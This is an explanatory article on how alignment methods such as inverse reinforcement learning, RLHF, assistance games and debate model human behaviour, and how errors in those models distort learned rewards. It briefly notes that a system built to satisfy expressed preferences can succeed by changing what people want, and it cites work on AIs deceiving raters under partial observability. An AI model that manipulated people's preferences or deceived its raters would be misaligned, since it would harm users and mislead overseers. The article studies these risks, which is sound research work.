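# How alignment methods hold up when their assumptions about human behaviour are false

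## What do alignment methods assume about people?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. What people want has proved too hard to write down in full, so most alignment methods learn it from people instead. Some methods have a system observe what a person does. Others ask people which of two answers they prefer, let them correct a system as it works, or have them judge an argument between two systems. In each case, the system has to infer people's values from a record of their behaviour.

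Different values, beliefs or mistakes can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a woman drives home by the longer of two roads. She may like the view, not know the short road, or have missed the turning. Her drive is good evidence of a taste for scenery in the first case and no evidence in the others. A method that learns from people therefore needs a human model, an assumption about how a person with given values and beliefs will behave. A system can then infer which values would have made the observed behaviour likely.

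*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) contrasts learning a person's goal with learning about the physical world. Given unlimited data, a system can learn how its environment works, but it cannot learn a person's goal without a further assumption that links goals to behaviour. Researchers use the term "identifiability" for whether unlimited data of a given kind would settle which values are the true ones.

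### Rewards, policies and three rules of behaviour

Most of these methods describe a person's situation as a series of steps. At each step the world is in some state, the person takes an action, and a new state follows. The transition function gives the probability of each new state, given the old state and the action. A reward function gives each step or outcome a numerical score, which represents what the person values. The return is the total reward over a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. Later rewards usually count for less, and the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps in the future adds 7.29 to the return. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

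Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. To do this, it needs a rule that connects the reward function to the policy. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies three such rules that most IRL algorithms use.

The simplest assumption is that the person follows an optimal policy. Each action then rules out every reward function under which a different action would have been better, so a single mistake rules out the true reward function.

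Boltzmann rationality makes room for slips. The person picks better actions more often, with probability rising exponentially in value:

P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(β × Q*(s, a))

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and Q*(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how strongly the person's choices depend on value. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the behaviour approaches the optimal policy. A person choosing between two actions that differ in value by one unit takes the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. The more value a mistake loses, the less often the person makes it.

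Boltzmann rationality is a weaker assumption than optimality because it allows people to choose badly, but it still makes the strong assumption that their choices are based on their true values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) stresses that Boltzmann rationality is not a model of learning. To describe someone who is still finding out which films they like, the paper has to replace the true values in the formula with the person's own changing estimates.

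The third rule is maximum causal entropy. Here the person maximises the expected discounted sum of

reward + α × entropy of the policy at the next state

where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions, and α is a weight. In effect the person earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. The difference from Boltzmann rationality shows up in planning. Imagine a walker who can take a short path along a cliff edge or a slightly longer one across a meadow. A Boltzmann walker favours the cliff, because Q* supposes perfect footing from the next step on. A maximum-entropy walker leans towards the meadow, where many different steps are all fine and there is more bonus to collect.

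### Feedback as choice

Watching someone act is only one source of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common frame for many others, and it is the most convenient way to see what the methods share. They treat each piece of human behaviour as a choice. To interpret it, a designer specifies a choice set, meaning the options the person is assumed to have been choosing among, and a "grounding" that translates each option into something the machine could do. The Boltzmann rule does the rest:

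P(person picks c) = exp(β × return of c) / sum over all options c′ of exp(β × return of c′)

In a comparison, the choice set is the two trajectories shown. In a demonstration, it is every trajectory the person could have performed, although nobody ever lists them. A person with an off switch chooses between pressing it, which makes the robot stand still from that moment, and doing nothing, which lets the robot carry on as planned. The robot can therefore infer from a press that standing still was probably better. (Hadfield-Menell shows separately that a machine unsure of the person's goal has an incentive to seek supervision.) An instruction is a choice among the things the person could have said. A robot told not to go into the water could comply by never moving, but someone who wanted it to stay put would have said that instead.

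The exponential form is convenient, but Jeon and colleagues also justify it by deriving it for a person who settles for good enough options, whose rewards fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions. A larger shortfall gives a smaller β.

The weak point is the choice set. When the options are implicit, the designer has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference. For example, if the driver on the long road never knew about the short road, it was not in her choice set, and a designer who included it would have guessed wrong.

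### The Bradley-Terry model

With two options, the Boltzmann rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(β × (return of A − return of B))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists call this formula the binary logit model.

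The Bradley-Terry formula is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of training general AI assistants. Human raters compare pairs of outputs, and a program fits a reward function that makes their choices as probable as possible under the formula. The developers then train the system to score well on that reward function. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, skips the separate reward function but keeps the formula.

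Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, identify two assumptions in this model of preferences. Only the difference between two scores matters, and preferences are transitive, so a rater who tends to prefer A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C. The first assumption limits what comparisons can reveal, because adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, and neither does doubling β while halving every score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which fairly describes how practitioners see it.

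In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built such assumptions into a working system. They asked contractors to compare video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. Their formula for predicting the raters' choices summed the predicted reward over each clip without discounting, which assumes that raters do not care when in the clip things happen. They also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This allowance caps the predicted chance of choosing the better clip at 95%, whereas without it the formula predicts that raters almost never err when the difference in reward is large enough.

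### Four methods compared

IRL and RLHF treat the person as a source of data, while an assistance game treats the person as a player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines such a game as one in which the person and the machine share the person's reward function, but only the person knows it. This changes the human model, because a person who knows that the machine is learning may do better by teaching it than by just doing the task.

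In their example, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48, so a person acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes this is expert behaviour, and started with no view about which is worth more, concludes that paperclips are probably worth much more than staples. It makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, giving up 0.04, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The robot would infer from one of each that a paperclip is worth exactly 0.5 if it assumed the person was an expert acting alone, but anything between about 0.45 and 0.55 if it assumed the person was teaching it.

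A machine in an assistance game must therefore predict how people respond to what it does. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, list the need for an accurate model of these responses as one of the main obstacles to using assistance games in complex settings. However, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to relax the assumption that the person is rational, while still assuming that the person is fully informed.

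Debate requires less of the human judge, who only picks a winner between two AI systems arguing for different answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, might disagree about how many prime numbers there are below some huge number. Alice splits the range in half and gives a count for each half. If her total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too. Bob points to a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. The debaters do the harder reasoning, and Irving and colleagues assume that they use the best arguments available.

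| Method | Rationality | Information | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL | The person acts optimally, or with noise of a known form, under a fixed policy | The person knows the state, the transition function and their own reward function | The person weighs all future rewards correctly |
| RLHF | Raters choose the higher-scoring option more often, by the Bradley-Terry formula | Raters see everything that affects the score | Raters add up the reward in what they are shown and do not look beyond it |
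| Assistance games | The person plays the best joint strategy, or follows some other human model that the designer supplies | The person knows the reward function; person and machine both see the state | The person foresees what the machine will learn from each action |
| Debate | The judge is reliable on the last small question, without large systematic errors | The judge may know little, because the debaters bring out what matters | The debaters plan, and play close to optimally |

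Two of the assumptions listed for RLHF are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the formula. The first concerns partial observability, where a rater sees only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) treats ordinary RLHF as ignoring this. The second concerns planning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of someone choosing between two cars partly by how well each will age. That choice reflects future rewards, but the standard formula explains it by rewards already in view.

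### Noise and systematic error

All four methods can tolerate some human error, but how much depends mostly on the kind of error. Random errors average out over many choices, but systematic errors don't, because they go in the same direction each time.

If answer A is worth one unit more than answer B and β = 1, raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model prefer A in 73% of comparisons. They are wrong more than a quarter of the time, but this hardly matters when many independent judgements are combined. The majority of 11 judgements favours B only about 5% of the time, and the majority of 101 practically never does. The program also recovers the size of the gap, since the model predicts a 73% rate for a one-unit difference.

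Now suppose that a confident tone sways raters as much as 1.5 units of quality would, and that only B has a confident tone. A's one-unit advantage becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and A wins just 38% of comparisons. The majority of eleven judgements still favours A about one time in five, but the majority of a hundred and one does so less than 1% of the time, so more data makes the wrong conclusion firmer. A program that doesn't account for tone will come to rate B half a unit above A. Nobody could detect the error from this pair's win rate alone, because unbiased raters would also choose A 38% of the time if B really were half a unit better.

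The size of the tone effect here is invented, but the type of error is familiar. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) notes that raters' preferences can reflect a response's length, persuasiveness or agreement with their own views. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) likewise distinguishes judges' random errors, which should average out during training, from their systematic errors, which remain a concern.

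### Misspecification

The program in the example goes wrong because it assumes that raters choose by worth alone, when they actually choose by worth plus tone. Such a mismatch between the human model and people's actual behaviour is called misspecification. In Skalse and Abate's formal version, g is the process that actually turns a person's reward function into behaviour, f is the process that the method assumes, and the human model is misspecified whenever f and g differ. Given unlimited data, the method finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if f were true. In the example, g gives A a 38% win rate, and the only difference in worth that produces 38% under f is −0.5.

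Skalse and Abate do not expect anyone to build a human model with no misspecification, except possibly in narrow domains, because the relation between preferences and actions is far more complex than any formula in use. They also point to observable differences between human data and data simulated from the standard rules. Designers can and often should add detail, but each addition brings another assumption about people. For example, Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This is probably more accurate than the plain formula, but it still assumes that every rater is equally likely to answer at random, whether the comparison is easy or hard.

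## Can a person's values be told apart from their mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a system cannot work out both what a person wants and how they tend to go wrong in pursuing it from behaviour alone, however much of it the system sees. So if every human model that designers write down will be somewhat wrong, having the system learn the model from behaviour alone will not solve the problem.

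Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill and biases. Applying p to R gives the person's policy, π = p(R). In these terms, a human model is a guess at p. They suppose that the system already knows π perfectly and can predict what the person would do in any situation, so it only has to find the right p and R.

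### The person who always takes the cake

If a woman takes cake whenever someone offers it, at least three accounts of her values and mistakes predict her behaviour perfectly. A machine designed to help her would act very differently depending on which account it used.

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | Advice to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | Cake 1, no cake 0 | Picks the highest reward | Bring cake |
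| Anti-rational cake hater | Cake −1, no cake 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Keep cake away |
| Creature of habit | Everything 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Nothing matters to her |

Watching her in more situations doesn't show which explanation is right. Suppose she prefers £5 to the cake, and the cake to 50p. She could be a cake lover who values the £5, the cake and the 50p at 5, 2 and 0.5 and picks the best option each time. She could also be a cake hater who values them at −5, −2 and −0.5 and always picks the worst, or a creature of habit with a habit for each choice.

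The theorem generalises this. For any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. To prove this, take the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Other ambiguities in IRL are milder. Adding the same amount to every reward is harmless, and a system can resolve some other ambiguities by watching a person who acts optimally in enough different environments. Here every reward function remains possible, and the potential loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a machine follows, under some reward function it falls short of the best achievable return by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

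### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists prefer the simple ones. The anti-rational cake hater looks contrived, so this preference might rule her out. Armstrong and Mindermann test this with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

Any program that splits a person's policy into a planner and a reward function can be turned into a program for the policy by adding one line that applies the planner to the reward function. No split can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Adding a few lines to that shortest program is enough to produce any of three splits. In the first, the planner follows the policy regardless of the reward function, which is zero everywhere. In the second, the reward function gives 1 for doing what the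 policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. The third is an anti-rational version of the second, with the reward function negated and a planner that chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward. All three are close to the shortest split possible.

The second of these splits is absurd when applied to a whole life, even though it seems sensible for the cake. It counts every typo and wrong turn as something the person wanted, so a machine that accepted it would never find a mistake to help with.

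The sensible split also has a mirror image of nearly equal length, in which the person wants the exact opposite and fails completely to get it. It is less certain that the sensible split is longer than the three artificial ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, because it has to include the strength of each bias. For example, anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on someone's estimates, seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational. But Armstrong and Mindermann present this step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. If people really do pursue goals imperfectly, a sensible split could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour.

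Even then, simplicity would be a poor guide. Under the usual weighting, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's initial probability, so a hypothesis whose program is ten bits shorter starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and a different language could reverse that advantage. Enough data would normally outweigh such an arbitrary starting point, but no amount can do so here, because all of the splits predict the same behaviour.

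A system can still predict what people will do despite the theorem, which covers only evidence from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this limit with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Only one possible hand could beat Alice's, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and be judging by the cards, which make her the likely winner. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit her call equally well. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided they knew which part of her brain represented "my chance of winning".

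### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn planners in practice, with as few extra assumptions as possible. They simulated people walking around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations or went out of their way to avoid them, or misjudged the risk of slipping sideways. Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. The researchers modelled the planner with a neural network that took in a map and a reward function and produced a policy.

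Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This assumption doesn't rule out a person who always does the opposite of what they want, so each of their two algorithms needed a further assumption.

Algorithm 1 assumes that what the person wants is known in some tasks. It trains the planner on 7,000 grids with known rewards, then keeps that planner fixed and infers the rewards in another 1,000. Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and assumes instead that the person is close to optimal. It trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

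Shah and colleagues scored each approach by planning a route with the rewards it inferred and measuring how much of the highest possible true reward that route collected.

| Approach | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 | 86.4% |
| Algorithm 2 without the near-optimal start | 2.6% |

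The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. When the simulated person was optimal, the version without the near-optimal start predicted their moves on new maps more accurately than the full algorithm did (72% against 64%). Yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless as a guide to what the person wanted.

Shah and colleagues had reservations about their own method because neural networks plan imprecisely. When they replaced the network with an exact calculation, the score for an optimal person rose from about 87% to 98%, and they concluded that the network's imprecision outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their full results are more favourable to learning biases. The exact calculation did well on all six people without noise, but it scored only 9% on two of the noisy ones and averaged 72% over all twelve, well below both algorithms.

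However, none of the twelve was a real person. Real people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they use different rules of thumb. That variation would undermine the assumption both algorithms share.

### Normative assumptions

Near-optimality and known rewards are both what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody could deduce from behaviour alone. They argue that people must already have such assumptions, because people constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree.

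One candidate assumption is that people mean it when they express regret. If a woman who ate cake says she shouldn't have, a system could count eating it as a mistake. Her sincerity has to be assumed because speech is behaviour too, and a cake lover who always misdescribed her own feelings would say the same thing. The essay *Normative assumptions* explains that asking people about their values is not enough, because people lie and have biases about themselves. Training a system on statements that other people have labelled as honest or dishonest only moves the problem to the labellers.

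The same essay illustrates the shared psychology that people rely on. Shoppers who have just heard a low random number offer less for a product, and nearly everyone calls this a bias. If they offer less because the seller has insulted them, the low offer seems more reasonable. If the insult and the sale are also being broadcast live, it seems entirely rational. The behaviour is the same each time, but people judge it by a rough theory of what matters to human beings, in which pride counts and random numbers don't. That theory is vague and varies between cultures.

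Researchers need a similar theory even when they set the reward themselves. An experimenter can pay volunteers for each point they score and treat the points as their reward function, but this assumes that the volunteers care more about the money than about, say, finishing early.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a more general assumption called resource rationality: people make good use of limited time and mental effort. Habits, for example, save people from having to plan. A system could use this assumption to work out which mistakes to expect, and it would give more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. The assumption would rule out the anti-rational cake hater, who puts effort into making herself miserable, but not a person who wants to do exactly what she does, including making typos. A system would therefore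 also need some assumption about which reward functions are plausible.

### Language models as a source of assumptions

Large language models have absorbed a great deal of what people have written about human motives and errors, so they might supply some of these assumptions. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested this for RLHF. For each comparison in the training data, a language model estimates the probability D that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets its own rationality parameter:

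β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, β is 0.98 for an answer that is 10% likely to reflect a bias. If the likelihood is 90%, β is 0.02, so the comparison hardly counts.

Horter and colleagues used test questions covering about 30 known biases, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model they trained with a fixed β gave the unbiased answer only about 1.7% of the time. Other fixed values didn't help, which makes sense because changing β equally for all comparisons rescales the scores but leaves the majority's choice on top. With a varying β, the model gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any of this training.

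The gains depended on whether the judging model could recognise the bias. For the 21 types of bias it identified more than 85% of the time, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points. For the four where it did little better than guessing, the improvement was at most one point. The judge also had some human help, since Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct it where it was consistently wrong. The conditions were favourable both because of this help and because the questions have agreed right answers. A rater who prefers a warmer or longer reply, by contrast, may be making a mistake or may simply like it better. Horter and colleagues see a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer.

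Language models' own biases are another difficulty. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that models copy human biases even from text that explicitly describes the behaviour as biased, and suggests that psychology papers about biases may make this worse. Models could still be useful as judges, because spotting a bias may be easier than avoiding it. In the main test by Horter and colleagues, a small model acting as judge picked out the more biased of two answers 82% of the time, although a closely related model often gave biased answers itself.

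### Is there a reward function to find?

Every approach so far assumes that a person has a reward function and that the difficulty is finding it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this. They think people construct preferences when they need to choose, drawing on reasons and values such as honesty, beauty or health, and that these values don't always share a common scale.

They give the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the options were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the matter, but it may well not. A reward function cannot represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. If the person wavered and chose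 each option half the time, a program using the Bradley-Terry model would infer that the options were equally good.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as they can, and then acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form their preferences partly through their dealings with AI systems. A system built only to satisfy the preferences people express can therefore succeed by changing what they want.

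One reply is to accept that the reward function doesn't exist yet and to build it. The essay *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known* gives the example of an AI system that asks someone what they really want. The person says money, and confirms it when asked again. A system that assumes people know their own reward function would then pursue money above everything else, whereas one that assumes they have only partial, simplified pictures of what they want would keep asking questions, such as whether they would still want to be rich if they had nothing to buy and everyone despised them. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes Armstrong's plan for combining such pictures into a single utility function. The plan first collects people's partial preferences, along with the context of each, and then sorts them by level, so that preferences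 about preferences come first.

This reply is reasonable, but it gives designers more to decide, because the result depends on the rule for combining preferences. Many purposes may not require such an elaborate construction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward functions are useful as compact approximations, and that learning them can work in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value off against another.

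Giving up on a fixed reward function doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem either. A three-stage model has more hidden parts than a model with only a planner and a reward function, so each part will be even harder to infer from behaviour alone. People can also construct their preferences badly, for example when a random number influences them, so a system still needs an assumption about which of their preferences to respect.

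## How much damage does a small error in the human model do?

Every human model will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much a small error changes the reward function the model produces. If the reward function is then only slightly wrong, each improvement to the model brings the system a little closer to what people want. But if a small error can make the reward function completely wrong, improving the model may not help much unless it becomes perfect.

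Two mathematical studies of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reach seemingly conflicting conclusions about how much damage a small error in the human model does, but their theorems are compatible because they define small and large errors differently. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, concluded that more accurate human models should generally lead to more accurate reward functions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors".

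### A tiny bias that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by one or more numbers, its parameters, written θ (theta). The method sees some of a person's actions and picks the θ that makes those actions most probable under its human model. To measure how wrong the model is, they use the KL divergence, which is the average of

log (actual probability of the action / probability that the model gives it)

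over the actions the person takes. A perfect model has a divergence of 0. If a person chooses between two options by tossing a coin and the model gives one of them a 57% chance, the divergence is about 0.01.

The first theorem gives a discouraging result for actions that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any human model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, in every state and for every reward function, but for whom the method's squared error in θ is more than half of the largest possible. The observed actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, so the error isn't due to unrepresentative data.

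In their example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is

a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ)

where θ also lies between 0 and 1. If θ is close to 1 the person wants high numbers, and if it is close to 0 they want low ones. The method sees a single choice, say 0.99, and infers that θ is close to 1. But this person has a strange bias. If their θ is below 0.001, and only then, they pick numbers in a minute interval around 0.99 about a billion times as often as the model predicts. The true θ could therefore be close to 0, at the opposite end of the scale. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person still picks a number from it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model describes them almost perfectly.

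Hong and colleagues don't expect to meet such people, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions that the method happened to observe. And 0.99 is "most likely" only in the rather technical sense that it has the highest probability density. The person picks from a narrow interval around 0.99 about a billion times more often than from an equally narrow interval around 0.98, but still picks a number below 0.5 about 62% of the time. Observing several dozen more choices from the same person would probably expose the mistake.

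### When the error stays in proportion

Their second theorem rules out such biases with a condition called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount c, so it can have only one peak. Once an action becomes less likely as a reward rises, it can't become more likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when the chocolate gets even better.

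If this holds for both the person and the model, and only one θ fits the person's behaviour best, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

The average covers only the states that the person visits, under their true reward function, so the model can be wrong about situations that never come up without affecting the average.

The reason is easiest to see with unlimited data. Each θ's score is the average log probability that the model gives to the person's actions. No θ can score higher than a perfect prediction, and the true θ falls short of one by exactly the KL divergence. The method picks the θ with the highest score, which therefore beats the true θ by at most the KL divergence. Because the score curve bends by at least c, a θ far from the peak would trail it by more than the KL divergence, so the true θ must be near the peak.

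The strength of this guarantee depends on c. Suppose θ is the difference in value between chocolate and vanilla, and the model is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The curvature is then p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing chocolate. It is 0.25 when the two choices are equally likely and shrinks as preferences get stronger. If θ can be anything from −3 to 3, c is the lowest curvature in that range, about 0.045. An average divergence of 0.01 then allows a typical error of up to about 0.67, on a scale six units wide. To halve the permitted error, researchers would have to cut the divergence to a quarter, because the bound applies to the squared error.

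Ordinary behaviour can violate the condition. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone in the middle of a 3-by-3 grid whose best move is up when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They also warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could infer a disastrously wrong reward function without knowing it.

They then apply the theorem to two common biases. People may have false beliefs about how the world responds to their actions, or they may be short-sighted and use too low a discount factor. In both cases the divergence is at most a constant times the size of the bias. For short-sightedness the constant is

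2 × number of actions × largest reward / ((1 − model's discount factor) × (1 − person's discount factor))

These constants can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 for the model and 0.95 for the person, this one is 30,000. The bound then allows the 0.03 gap between the discount factors to produce a divergence of up to 900. That rules out almost nothing, since a divergence of 0.01 already means predicting 57% instead of 50%.

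The experiments are more reassuring than the bounds. Hong and colleagues simulated people crossing three 8-by-4 grids. Each grid had a goal worth 3, a waypoint worth 1 and patches of lava that trapped the walker with no reward. On 30% of moves, the walker went in a direction they hadn't chosen. The method had to infer the goal's value. Some of the simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping and headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much closer and safer. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In all three grids, the error in the inferred reward rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

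The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The method had to infer the pad's location from how the player flew. Some of the simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed, and others were still learning the game.

For the final test, ten people played a version of the game with simpler controls. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate their pooled play and treated this program as the true human policy. It tended to misjudge gravity and crash before it had moved far enough sideways. They then tried a series of human models, starting with a near-perfect player and mixing in more and more of the imitation program. The error in the inferred position of the pad shrank as the model came closer to the program, and small errors in the model never produced a terrible result.

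This supports their optimism, but the tests were easy in two ways. Each had a single unknown number, so the method could never confuse one combination of rewards with another. The series of human models also moved directly toward the correct one. Researchers who improve a human model don't know what the correct model is, and they may correct one bias while leaving another that used to cancel it out.

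### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate asked which errors in the human model do no harm, given unlimited data. Under their weaker standard, an error is harmless if the learned reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one. The stronger standard requires both functions to rank all policies in the same order. The full ranking matters in practice because a system often can't find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

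A method that assumes people act optimally fails both standards. It tolerates no misspecification, and it couldn't recover the full ranking even if people did act optimally, because their behaviour would show which action is best but not how the others compare.

The Boltzmann model does better, leading to the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person would choose three dishes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and a real person with the same tastes chooses them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time. The method identifies the favourite correctly but reverses the order of the other two. Skalse and Abate prove that this condition is exact, so the method goes wrong whenever a bias makes an inferior option the most popular, as in the earlier example of raters swayed by a confident tone.

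To recover the full ranking of policies, the Boltzmann model has to be right about everything except β. An error in β only rescales the inferred rewards, which doesn't change the ranking. The maximum causal entropy model can likewise recover the ranking only if it is right about everything except α, the weight on unpredictability.

### The STARC distance

These standards are strict, because a reward function that is almost right fails them just as a useless one does. To say how wrong a reward function is, we need a measure of its distance from the correct one. Adding up the squared differences between the two sets of numbers, as Hong and colleagues do with θ, can be misleading. If we multiply every reward by 1,000, the new function is very far from the original by this measure, yet it ranks all policies in the same order. If all the rewards are tiny and we reverse their signs, the new function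 is very close to the original but ranks all policies in the opposite order.

In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance instead. It first removes differences between reward functions that have no effect on the ranking of policies. One of these is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ (phi) to each state and adds

γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

to the reward for each step, where γ (gamma) is the discount factor. Suppose a café has Φ = 10, everywhere else has 0, and γ is 0.9. Walking into the café then earns an extra 9, and walking out costs an extra 10. The cost comes one step later, so on the way in it counts for 9, and the visit is worth exactly what it was before. The ranking also stays the same if we move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average.

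Many versions of a reward function differ only in these two ways. The STARC distance takes the smallest version of each reward function, meaning the one with the lowest sum of squares, and scales it to length 1. It is then half the straight-line distance between the two results:

STARC distance = ½ × ‖standardised R₁ − standardised R₂‖

A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. By Skalse and Abate's formula, a distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. They describe this as nearly orthogonal, or almost unrelated, which is a little too strong because unrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart. But 0.5 is still a very large error, since a reward function that values all policies equally, and so contains no information about what the person wants, is also 0.5 away from the true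 one.

The main argument for this distance is that it limits how much harm a system can do by following the wrong reward function. Suppose the system switches to a policy that the learned reward function rates at least as highly as the old one. Then

loss in true return ≤ U × STARC distance × (best possible true return − worst possible true return)

where U is a constant. The reverse also holds, in that a large distance means that some such switch would be costly. Squared distance gives no such assurance in either direction.

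### Small errors that reverse the ranking

By this measure, the Boltzmann model is very fragile. Skalse and Abate show that it keeps the error in the inferred reward below a given size only if the person behaves exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person with a nearby reward function would. Three kinds of small error in the human model break this condition.

The most general kind of small error is a small change in behaviour. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, someone who values A 0.01 more than B chooses A 50.25% of the time. If they valued B 0.01 more instead, they would choose A 49.75% of the time. These rates differ by only half a percentage point, but the two reward functions rank A and B in opposite orders, so they are at the maximum distance of 1. The same problem arises with every human model in which a small change in the rewards leads to a small change in behaviour, including the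 Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models.

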